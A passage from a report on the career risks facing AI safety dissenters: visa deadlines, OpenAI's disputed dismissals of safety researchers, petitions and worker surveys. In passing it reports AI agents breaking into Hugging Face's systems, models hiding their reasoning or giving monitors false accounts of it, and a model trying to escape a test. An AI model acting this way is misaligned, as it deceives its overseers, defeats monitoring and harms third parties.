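The older fee would become a bigger problem for dissenters if the courts revived it and DHS abolished the grace period. It applied mainly to petitions for workers outside the country, so a dismissed researcher who had to leave at once could cost a new employer $100,000 more to hire than if they had stayed.

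### Britain

DeepMind's foreign staff in London can face a similar deadline. The Skilled Worker visa ties its holder to a licensed sponsor, who must tell the Home Office when the job ends. The Home Office then normally cuts the worker's remaining permission to stay to 60 days, counted from its decision rather than from the dismissal. Its letter can take weeks to arrive, so people often have more than 60 days after losing the job, but they can't rely on that. The next employer also needs a licence, and the worker generally can't start until the Home Office has approved a new application, whereas an H-1B holder in the United States can start sooner.

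Non-compete clauses, which are unenforceable in California, can make Britain's 60-day deadline harder to meet. A researcher with a valid six-month non-compete can't join a rival AI company in that time. They would need a temporary sponsor outside frontier AI, perhaps a university, or would have to leave Britain and apply again later.

The Global Talent visa doesn't depend on an employer, so dismissal doesn't affect the holder's right to stay. It requires recognition as a leader or potential leader in a field, usually through an endorsement, and many DeepMind researchers would presumably qualify. The number who hold one isn't public. A researcher who accepted a Skilled Worker visa because the company's lawyers were arranging it may not regret that choice until a dispute has begun.

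### How far visas hold people in place

Using the National Survey of College Graduates, a large American survey, Hunt and Xie (2019) found in *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* that skilled workers on temporary visas changed jobs voluntarily about as often as similar natives, which suggests that visas don't bind them tightly to their employers. But moves jumped when visa holders received permanent residence, which suggests that some had been putting off a move until then. In an earlier version of the research, Hunt (2017) estimated that the green-card application reduced mobility by about 20%. From people's reasons for moving, Hunt concluded that applicants would accept a small professional setback, but not a large one, for permanent access to the American labour market.

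Other evidence suggests a stronger effect. In research summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, economists compared workers who had gained permanent residence with similar workers still on restricted visas. Permanent residence raised the probability of a job-to-job move by 21.7 percentage points over three years, and earnings by 5.7%, as people moved to higher-paying firms. This comparison is a better measure of how a visa affects its holder, because it matches workers on traits that researchers can't easily observe. The results may not carry over to frontier AI companies, which compete unusually hard for staff.

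Like the figures on moves between AI companies, all of this research covers people who chose to move, and portability makes that fairly easy. A fired dissenter has only the 60-day grace period. The finding that visa holders move almost as freely as natives is therefore good evidence that they can leave an employer they dislike, but not that they can safely dissent.

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns with their work and interviewed 21 of them. Immigration was among the things that limited what people felt able to do about their concerns. One interviewee said that Indians on H-1Bs often had to find a job very quickly or leave the country, and so "you end up taking whatever is available". He said he would leave a job himself only if he had another lined up.

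That condition rules out some of the more effective tactics in the study. An engineer who worked on hospital software told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not put patients at risk with a rushed update, and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. An H-1B holder who said the same thing could lose the right to stay in the country if the manager chose to fire them. Quietly looking for another job is much safer, but it does not delay the update.

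Another engineer in the study did not feel exposed. He recalled that every developer he knew still had work during the 2008 financial crash, usually finding a new job within a week or two of losing one. He thought engineers with this security had a duty to make trouble over ethics. The disagreement may depend on whether an engineer can manage a short gap between jobs.

The participants volunteered because they had ethical concerns, so Widder and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate how common any concern is. The interviews also date from 2022 and cover the software industry in general. They show how a visa can discourage dissent, but not how many people at OpenAI or Anthropic it affects. Union organisers at Google, DeepMind's parent, still think the problem is serious enough to campaign on. Parul Koul, the engineer who leads the Alphabet Workers' Union, told Allyn that supporting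 H-1B holders had become more urgent under the administration's heightened vetting, although Koul was concerned about layoffs.

### Risk from the government

Visa holders also have to consider how the government might react to what they say, even if their employer doesn't mind it. Since 2025 the State Department has reviewed the online presence of all H-1B applicants and told them to make their social-media profiles public. It says it is looking for people who are inadmissible, including those who may threaten national security or public safety. Criticising an AI company is not among these grounds, but a researcher who has argued publicly about AI regulation or military uses of AI can't know how an official will read the posts, and may need that official's approval to return from a trip abroad.

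In its October filing for investors, Anthropic warned that its positions on AI policy could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", Rahman reports. Companies list risks broadly in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic had evidence the government was planning such actions. But the risk was plausible, because the Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military uses of its models.

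In this case, staff on visas would suffer for their employer's dissent. An American employee who wants Anthropic to take a harder line with the government may hesitate if a teammate could lose a visa over it.

Some foreign researchers outside the companies say they have already stopped speaking out. In March 2026 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members study technology from outside the industry, sued the administration over its policy of denying visas to or deporting noncitizens it considers responsible for "censoring" Americans online. According to GBH, a public broadcaster, the complaint describes a professor who stopped writing opinion articles about their research for fear of losing an H-1B visa. Another academic, who studies online harms to children, left the country. These accounts are anonymous and come from one side of a lawsuit, but they describe specific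 actions, which are better evidence of fear than general statements of worry.

The policy targets social media work such as fact-checking and content moderation, not people who criticise AI companies. The coalition's director, Brandi Geurkink, argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The U.S. is targeting researchers who help us understand the effects* that it reaches further, and said AI researchers were now worried about publishing work on, for example, the use of untested surveillance technology in autonomous military systems. By May, the court had heard arguments on the coalition's request to block the policy.

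A researcher with a green card doesn't depend on an employer for the right to stay, but only citizenship removes most of the risk from the government. A content moderation expert in the complaint had a green card and still moved to more "politically neutral" topics and stopped travelling abroad. Imran Ahmed, who runs a group that studies online hate, also has a green card, and he had to go to court to stop the government from detaining him.

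Security rules could also keep foreign researchers from frontier work while they are still employed. If the government or a company restricted access to the most capable models by nationality, a safety researcher might lose access to the models they were hired to study. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue against excluding people this way and say that risk-based vetting would protect national security while letting American companies keep recruiting the best researchers. Vetting would still hurt dissenters if a dispute over sensitive information, like the one at OpenAI in October, counted against them.

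### Who has the most protection

The 60-day grace period may be long enough for a well-known researcher on an H-1B. If the chance of an offer is 70% each month, the chance of getting one within two months is 91%, and a frontier company has lawyers who can file quickly. Barret Zoph had a new job on the day he was fired. Someone who found work that quickly could keep a visa even if DHS abolished the grace period, provided the new employer acted fast enough.

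Strong researchers can also apply for a green card without their employer. One route requires proof of extraordinary ability, and another requires work important enough to the country for the government to waive the usual job offer requirement. A frontier researcher with influential papers has a fair chance at either. The employer can't withdraw the petition, and a dismissal doesn't automatically end it. But a pending petition doesn't by itself give the researcher a right to stay, and people born in India or China may have to wait for a green card to become available.

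Applicants who have reached the final stage are safer, because they can usually stay and work in the country while they wait, even if their H-1B job ends. They need to keep their work permits valid, which has become harder. In December 2025, DHS cut the maximum length of permits for some categories from five years to 18 months, and slow renewals have left some people temporarily unable to work, according to an employers' briefing by Faegre Drinker (2026).

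These protections favour the people who already benefit from having scarce skills. A senior scientist can get an O-1, a self-petitioned green card and several job offers, largely because of the same achievements. A junior researcher whose best work is confidential may struggle to prove extraordinary ability to an immigration officer, and a programme manager may have no published work. Their employer's sponsorship may be their only practical way to stay.

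No frontier AI researcher appears to have said publicly that a visa kept them silent. People still on visas are unlikely to say so, because doing so would draw attention to a complaint they had decided to keep quiet. Former visa holders who now have green cards or citizenship could speak more safely, and there must be many of them. Their silence is mild evidence that visas are seldom the main reason researchers keep quiet, although some may still have unvested shares or need a good reference.

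## Dismissals disputed as retaliation, and dissent that went unpunished

Shares, references and visas make losing a job more harmful, but dissenters suffer that harm only if the company dismisses them or shuts them out. The chance of this (p in the expected-cost formula) is harder to estimate than the harm. Companies hardly ever admit to firing someone for dissent, so the two sides give different accounts of nearly every known case. The recent cases below all come from OpenAI. They are few compared with the thousand or more people at AI companies who publicly called for a slowdown in 2026, apparently without being punished.

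### The October 2026 dismissals

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's contact for METR in the investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Separately, he was trying to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models "monitorable", meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice if it plans something harmful. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) relies on the three's own letter in crediting her with coining "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

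The trouble seems to have started on 1 September, when The Information reported that Astra, a new OpenAI model, used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, the company's security team called the three into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, the other group examining the July incident. It reportedly found that chats with Greenblatt were set to delete themselves (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity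 incidents’*, 2026).

OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Each later described the reason they had heard.

| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong or when |
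| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not act on her request to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes |

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of the Astra story or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that Korbak believed his close contact with the evaluators was within the rules, and that OpenAI was developing its policies for such an investigation "in real time". They said Balesni had the support of executives and board members, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.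 Forlini reports that they also feared OpenAI would use the firings to justify dropping METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed such auditors and to preserve its ability to monitor its models.

OpenAI said it agreed with those recommendations but denied retaliating. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo by an unnamed research leader praised their safety work and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." When TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken, the company did not directly answer, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR. Its silence is weak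 evidence for either side because it needs OpenAI's permission to do this kind of work.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, though such letters don't oblige a company to answer. No reply seems to have become public by early December.

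### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive, whom Tech Brew (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, named as Ryan Beiermeister. She had opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to the American radio station KFGO. Sayidali and colleagues add that she had raised concerns about child safety, that she was dismissed within weeks of her objections, and that OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to them.

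Sayidali and colleagues think almost no one could prove that this was retaliation. They are probably right, but OpenAI would find it nearly as hard to prove publicly that it wasn't. If a colleague had complained about Beiermeister, the company had to take the complaint seriously regardless of her views on the product, and it could not publish the evidence without exposing the colleague.

The dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 look more like the October case. Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* first reported that OpenAI had fired both for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the team preparing to control AI systems more capable than people. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The firings followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon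 UK, but nobody outside OpenAI knew what the two had supposedly leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* suggested that they might have leaked the existence of Q*, a secret reasoning project, mainly because that was the only big recent leak and their work seemed to fit.

Aschenbrenner says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also says he had already received an official warning over his security memo to the board. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had said the memo was why it was firing him rather than just warning him again. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure. Another possible motive is that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined the failed attempt to remove Altman five months before the firing. So even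 someone who distrusts the official reason can't be sure that he was fired over safety. Izmailov does not seem to have given a public account.

### Judging whether a stated reason is a pretext

A pretext is a stated reason for a dismissal that hides the real one, though the stated reason may still be true. For example, a company could discover that a critic had broken a rule that many employees break, and punish only the critic. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, something similar happened to him. The company considered the document a real offence, but it dismissed him rather than warning him because of the memo. A false reason is not always a pretext. Managers who dismiss someone because they honestly but wrongly believe that person leaked a secret may be careless or unfair, but they are not retaliating.

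Courts can't observe managers' motives directly, so they look at how soon the dismissal followed the dissent, how the company treated other people who did the same thing, whether its explanation changed, and what people wrote down at the time. Outsiders can ask the same questions about the October case, even though the law may not protect what the three did.

A dismissal soon after a complaint is suspicious, but the US Supreme Court limited this inference in *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), where an employer transferred an employee after she sued. The court held that when an employer goes ahead with something it was already considering, that is not evidence of retaliation.

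In the October case, the dates are consistent with both explanations. All three researchers had posted on X in September in favour of pacing or about safety concerns, and they lost their jobs on 1 October. But the Astra article also appeared in September, and a leak inquiry unrelated to their opinions that began then might well have ended around 1 October. Safety staff also raise concerns all the time, and if someone objects once a month, a dismissal for any reason will come within a month of an objection.

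*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion piece by three supporters of whistleblowers, highlights different dates. On 12 September Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 29 September OpenAI's president signed a White House accord under which AI companies would work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and two days later the company fired its technical contact for one such group.

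This looks bad, but a company can sincerely want evaluators to have more access and still insist on deciding what they see. The bad timing also gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI was inventing an excuse to get rid of its critics, since it could have chosen a better week. OpenAI had another reason to be strict about secrets at the time. Free Press Journal notes that a few weeks earlier police had arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

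Comparing how OpenAI treated other staff who did similar things is potentially the most informative test, but outsiders can barely apply it. To know whether OpenAI singled out Korbak, they would need to know how other employees communicated with METR and Redwood, and whether anyone else broke the same rules and received only a warning. Many people in the AI industry use Signal, and some of Korbak's colleagues must have used disappearing messages too. For Wang, the right comparison is with other staff who opened an email they shouldn't have and reported it straight away. Dismissal would be an extraordinary punishment for that alone, but OpenAI says there was more than one violation.

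Many other OpenAI employees supported a slowdown, and no report suggests that OpenAI fired them for it. Two of the three, unlike most of those employees, had close contact with outside safety groups, and they say this contact was what OpenAI complained about. So the three were probably not fired for their views alone. It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI objected to secrets leaving the company or to outsiders learning inconvenient things about safety, because a single message to an evaluator can do both.

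The 2024 case similarly raises the question of whether OpenAI uses its secrecy rules against safety staff as a group. Most of the people in its publicly disputed firings over sensitive information had worked on safety. Another possible explanation is that safety staff break those rules more often, since their work requires them to talk to outsiders. It would help to know how many engineers and salespeople OpenAI has fired for the same offences, but that number isn't public, and undisputed firings rarely make the news.

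An employer that gives different reasons for a dismissal in the meeting, in a letter and in court may have invented all of them. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), an age discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that a jury that finds the employer's stated reason false may, but need not, infer that the real reason was illegal.

OpenAI's public explanation has been fairly consistent. On 1 October it said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The phrase "pattern of misconduct" made the accusation more serious but did not really change it.

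This public account differs from what the three say they heard in private. Korbak says OpenAI gave him only one reason, which was how he communicated with METR. Publicly, OpenAI has not tied the firings to METR and says the misconduct went further. The company may have told Korbak about only one of several violations, or it may have looked for others once the firing became controversial. The researchers' account may have gaps too. Press coverage of their letter and posts in the following days did not mention the phone checks or the deleted messages, which came out about two weeks later.

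Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing. That is legal for an at-will employee, but it is odd after what the company calls a thorough investigation, and it makes it easier for the company to change its story later. The investigation presumably produced notes, and some of the researchers' claims would be easy to check against company records. Wang's request to the IT department should have left a dated ticket, and her message to the executive should also be dated. Balesni's managers can check whether they have messages in which he told them what he was sharing. If OpenAI was writing its policy on evaluators during the investigation, it matters a great deal whether each rule existed on the day Korbak supposedly broke it.

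People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, so their use here is weak evidence of a leak, but the deleted messages may also have been the best evidence that there was no leak. If Greenblatt or one of the three kept a copy, it hasn't been published.

The public evidence doesn't show that the firings were retaliation. It fits a real leak inquiry that found breaches of some kind at least as well as it fits a plan to remove critics. It also fits a middle case in which managers already tired of the three judged their breaches more harshly than anyone else's. OpenAI's refusal to give details is only weak evidence against the company, since lawyers usually advise companies to say little about dismissals, whether or not they have something to hide. But OpenAI is the side that could clear this up, and in two months it hasn't.

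### People who dissented and kept their jobs

More than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed the "pacing the frontier" letter in July 2026, after the hack. Nobody seems to have reported a dismissal for signing it. If each signer had faced the same independent risk of dismissal, a risk of 0.3% would have given only a 5% chance that none of them lost their job:

**(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05**

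By this reasoning, the risk was probably below 0.3%. Even if the October firings were entirely about pacing and all three researchers had signed, the risk would be three in a thousand, or 0.3%.

The signers' risks weren't really independent, however, because a company decides once whether to punish its staff for signing, and that decision covers all of them. The letter is therefore closer to a few tests, one for each company, than to a thousand. It also can't show whether signers were punished in quieter ways, such as a smaller share grant or a worse project, which they might not recognise as punishment for a year or more.

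Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. According to NPR, the hack at OpenAI contributed to his decision, and his warnings about where AI was heading caught lawmakers' attention. His resignation led Evan Hubinger and another colleague to back some of his criticisms while still working at Anthropic, and nothing public suggests that the company punished either of them.

In some ways, this is better evidence of tolerance than the pacing letter. They backed complaints about their employer under their own names, a few weeks before Anthropic filed for a public share sale, when bad publicity could have been very expensive. But Hubinger is senior and hard to replace. Anthropic has always told the public that AI could be extremely dangerous, so a researcher who repeats this stays close to the company's position. Firing either of them would also have made Coxon look right. A junior researcher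 at a company with a different public image can't expect the same treatment.

Some dissent ends in neither punishment nor change. Months before the hack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. There is no report that OpenAI punished the two, but their names aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether they still work there. If most internal objections like theirs go unpunished, the overall chance of losing a job over dissent is very low, but nobody outside the companies can count such objections.

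### Why a small risk can still keep people quiet

Someone deciding whether to speak mostly wants to know the risk for people who did the same thing, not the average risk for all dissenters, and that group may be tiny. The table below uses the invented researcher from earlier, who would lose $3.2 million if fired. The figures are based on the worst reading of the October case, in which OpenAI fired all three people for dissent. The group size of 1,000 is roughly the real number of signers, and the other two sizes are invented.

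| People the researcher compares themselves with | Number | Share dismissed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who signed the pacing letter | 1,000 | 0.3% | $9,600 |
| OpenAI staff who publicly raise safety concerns | 100 | 3% | $96,000 |
| OpenAI staff in regular contact with outside safety groups | 20 | 15% | $480,000 |

Based on the same three firings, the expected cost is trivial in the top row and more than a year's salary in the bottom row. A researcher who thinks there is only an even chance that the firings were about dissent would halve these figures, but the $240,000 left in the bottom row is still a lot to risk to speak more frankly with METR.

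Small risks also add up for people who have to take them repeatedly. If each contact with an outside evaluator carried a 1% risk of dismissal, someone with 50 such contacts would have about a 40% chance of losing their job. Korbak's job involved talking to METR repeatedly, whereas people sign a petition only once.

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rare punishment can deter as well as a common one if it is severe enough, since deterrence depends roughly on the probability of punishment multiplied by the penalty. But in a 2013 review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the sentence. If the same is true of AI researchers, a few dismissals among hundreds of critics shouldn't frighten them much. However, they probably think about rare disasters more carefully than most offenders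 do, and they would also know the dismissed people personally. Wang's message to those still at OpenAI was "You could be next, without being told why", and colleagues who knew her may find that more persuasive than the low rate of dismissals.

It is also unclear what employees would have to do to stay safe. The reasons the three report range from messages to an evaluator to an email opened by accident, and the inquiry extended to their personal phones. A cautious colleague might copy a manager into every message to METR, stop chatting with friends at other safety organisations, or leave an evaluator's awkward question unanswered. OpenAI could reduce this fear fairly easily by telling staff which kinds of acts broke which rules, without saying who did what.

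If the firings scare most of OpenAI's safety staff out of risky conversations, the company will have little reason to fire anyone over them next year. Dismissals could then fall to zero, and an outsider who looks only at that number would think dissent had become safer.

### Why it is safer to sign with a thousand others

The number of signatures on a petition sets a ceiling on the average risk to each signer:

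**highest average risk = number the company can afford to lose ÷ number who sign**

If OpenAI were willing to lose at most five employees, it could fire everyone who signed a petition with five names, but no more than 1% of those who signed one with 500. Early signers have to trust that others will follow, unless organisers collect names privately and publish them together once there are enough.

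The pacing letter's request probably also protected its signers. They called for an industry-wide slowdown rather than accusing any one employer, and they revealed no secrets. By September, some executives of the top AI companies were also calling for ways to avert disaster, including slowing down, so signers at those companies were in little conflict with their leaders.

But dissenting as part of a large group doesn't protect employees from an investigation into something else. A company that searched the phones and inboxes of a thousand employees thoroughly enough would find that many had broken rules, and it could choose which violations to act on. People who are prominent in a popular cause, as Wang was, also stand out from its other supporters. There is no evidence that OpenAI fired her for coining a word. But Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*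 (2026) describes all three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny, so the company would have known who they were long before it asked for their phones.

The safest kind of dissent also tends to be the least informative. The public can learn from a thousand signatures that many insiders are worried, but not what any of them has seen. An evaluator investigating an accident needs specific facts that perhaps ten people know, so the company would have few people to question if one of those facts got out.

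## What researchers say about the risk to their careers

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, after working on its team for controlling very capable AI. He signed the company's non-disparagement agreement so that he could still sell his shares. By the time he gave an interview to TIME that June, OpenAI had told him that it did not intend to enforce the agreement. He still thought he could lose money by speaking, and said he "might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars".

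Saunders feared losing money he had already earned, but didn't say he expected trouble finding work. His worry was reasonable because OpenAI, despite promising not to cancel anyone's vested units, could still have left him out of its share sales. He and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign the agreement, also told TIME that broad confidentiality terms made it risky to speak even without a ban on criticism. A former employee can say that a company has stopped caring about safety, but the facts that would persuade a sceptic are usually confidential.

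### Thirteen signatures and one post

Both men signed *A Right to Warn*, the letter that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published that week. The signatories wrote, "Some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", citing earlier cases in the industry. Axios reported that they asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

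Six of the thirteen signed anonymously.

| | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |

Of the eleven OpenAI signers, all four current employees withheld their names, while five of the seven former employees gave theirs. If working there made no difference, the chance that all four current employees would be among the six anonymous signers would be about 5%. The pattern is therefore probably not an accident, though eleven people are a very small sample. The two anonymous former employees are harder to explain, since OpenAI could no longer fire them. They may have been worried about their shares or their next employer, or may have disliked publicity.

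Signing doesn't prove that the signer was afraid. Neel Nanda, the only current employee who signed by name, said at the time that he had nothing in particular to warn about at his current or former employers.

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, argued that safety work depends on colleagues keeping one another's confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". Sixteen months later he thought his own career might be in danger because of something he had posted.

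Achiam was OpenAI's head of mission alignment by 10 October 2025, when Nathan Calvin accused the company of using its legal fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. OpenAI had subpoenaed documents from Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time staff, where Calvin was general counsel. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who also received a subpoena. He said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk didn't fund him if it had just asked. OpenAI defended the subpoenas as a normal part of the lawsuit.

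Achiam replied to Calvin in a personal capacity. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025) quotes his opening words: "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career I will say". He then said that the company's behaviour didn't seem great and that the company should not become a frightening power.

His post was mild and apparently revealed nothing confidential. It commented on a public accusation, and a former colleague, Steven Adler, suspected that almost nobody at OpenAI had known about the tactics, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*. Yet he, a senior employee, thought the post might endanger his "whole career", not just his job. He may have been thinking of other employers, or he may have exaggerated slightly to show he was serious. He did say "possibly", and he posted it anyway.

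No other serving employee of a frontier AI company seems to have publicly described their own criticism as a career risk in 2025 or 2026. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said that colleagues were afraid to speak, but they were describing other people's fear after losing their own jobs. The shortage of such statements is not reassuring, because employees who are badly frightened of speaking up are unlikely to say so publicly.

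### What people tell reporters without giving their names

In November 2026 more than two dozen people told Axios about arguments inside Anthropic and OpenAI over unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) names none of them. The sources said the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

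The fears Mills reports from these two dozen sources are about the models, and about executives putting profits before safety, rather than about the sources' own jobs. Not all of the sources were employees, since some of the people who described the debates were outside the two companies. Those inside had a reason to stay anonymous even if their managers agreed with them, because the results of internal tests are confidential and a company can fire someone for leaking them.

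Employees had already expressed the general worry under their own names. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the "pacing the frontier" letter, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). In September, Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote that AI development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by his chief executive. Mills's sources added details about particular tests and disagreements, but only anonymously.

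The 2026 letter had almost ninety times as many signatures as the 2024 letter, but fear may not have fallen nearly that much. The 2024 letter accused AI companies of having strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and asked them to give up some power over their staff. The 2026 letter made its request to the US government and accused no employer.

Insiders have also used intermediaries. In March 2024, the co-author of a report commissioned by the US State Department told TIME that concern among employees of leading AI companies was "difficult to overstate" (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*). An intermediary protects the employees, but the public has to trust someone else's summary of what they said. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* (2026) collects the stories of six named and sixteen anonymous whistleblowers from frontier AI and big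 technology companies. AIWI helps whistleblowers, so its collection probably contains more anonymous cases than a random sample would.

### The Movchan Agency survey

Surveys can reach people who would never write to a reporter. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), published on 26 October, reports a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency rather than a research institute. Of the AI workers surveyed, 82% said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why they had stayed silent, 42% named fear of blacklisting in the industry and 40% named fear of losing equity or vesting.

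Those last two figures appear to cover only the people who had stayed silent. If so, about 34% of all respondents (42% of 82%) had kept quiet for fear of blacklisting and about 33% for fear of losing equity. Some people may have given both reasons, so the share who gave at least one could be from 34% to 67%.

Mousicos doesn't say how many people answered, how the agency found them or what it meant by an "AI worker". The number of respondents matters least. If 100 randomly chosen people answered, chance alone could easily move the 82% by about eight points in either direction, and with 1,000 people by about two. But a large sample doesn't help if most of the people in it work outside frontier companies. Suppose 500,000 people worldwide build AI products and 10,000 of them work at frontier companies. A random survey of 500 AI workers would then include about ten people from those companies,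 and the figures of 42% and 40% would mostly describe people at start-ups, banks and software firms.

The survey question was also broad. It covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who let a colleague oversell a chatbot's accuracy would count alongside someone who had seen a model try to escape from a test. The answers may still be true, but a marketing agency benefits from news coverage, which gives it a reason to prefer questions that produce large numbers.

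Silence at work is also very common outside AI. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in industries such as consulting and finance, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared being seen as troublemakers. So 82% would be unremarkable for almost any group of office workers. The reasons people gave Movchan are more informative, because blacklisting is a bigger threat in a field with few employers, and only some workers have unvested shares to lose.

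I would therefore treat the survey as weak evidence that these two fears are common somewhere in the AI industry, and as almost no evidence of how common they are at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### AIWI's survey of frontier insiders

AIWI surveyed insiders at AI companies, who were probably scarce in Movchan's sample. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the early results in a 2025 episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, "The AI Whistleblower Initiative". He estimated that only a few thousand people worldwide are well placed to notice the most serious problems. AIWI made a separate survey link for each company, sent the links to insiders directly and through its network, and collected no names or contact details. It later added a public call for responses.

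About half the respondents had little confidence that they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious risk. At least 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. About 55% worked at companies that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, but these respondents didn't know it existed or where to find it. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand a report or act on it.

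Koch didn't say how many people answered, which matters a great deal when the result is unanimous. If ten randomly chosen insiders all agreed, it would still be quite possible that a quarter of insiders disagreed. If fifty agreed, the share who disagreed would probably be below 6%. AIWI's respondents were also not randomly chosen. They were the people a whistleblowing charity could reach who were willing to answer, so they may have been unusually distrustful of official channels.

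None of these percentages measures fear for one's career. The half who couldn't tell whether their concern was serious may have kept quiet because they were unsure, and a guarantee against dismissal wouldn't remove that doubt. Someone who sees odd behaviour in one test may need a colleague's opinion of it more than legal advice.

Fear is more evident in the written answers. One respondent expected that using the official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Koch described quotations like these as rephrased, so readers shouldn't rely much on their exact wording. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that at least one former insider said managers would automatically learn who had taken the whistleblowing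 training. An employee who believed this might avoid the training and so not learn which reports the law protects.

"Subtle, indirect consequences" could mean a poor review, a duller project or a new team. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern in which idealistic employees at technology companies speak out, and the company then dissolves their team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The researchers may keep their salaries, shares and visas but lose the work they joined to do, and they would not appear in a list of dismissals.

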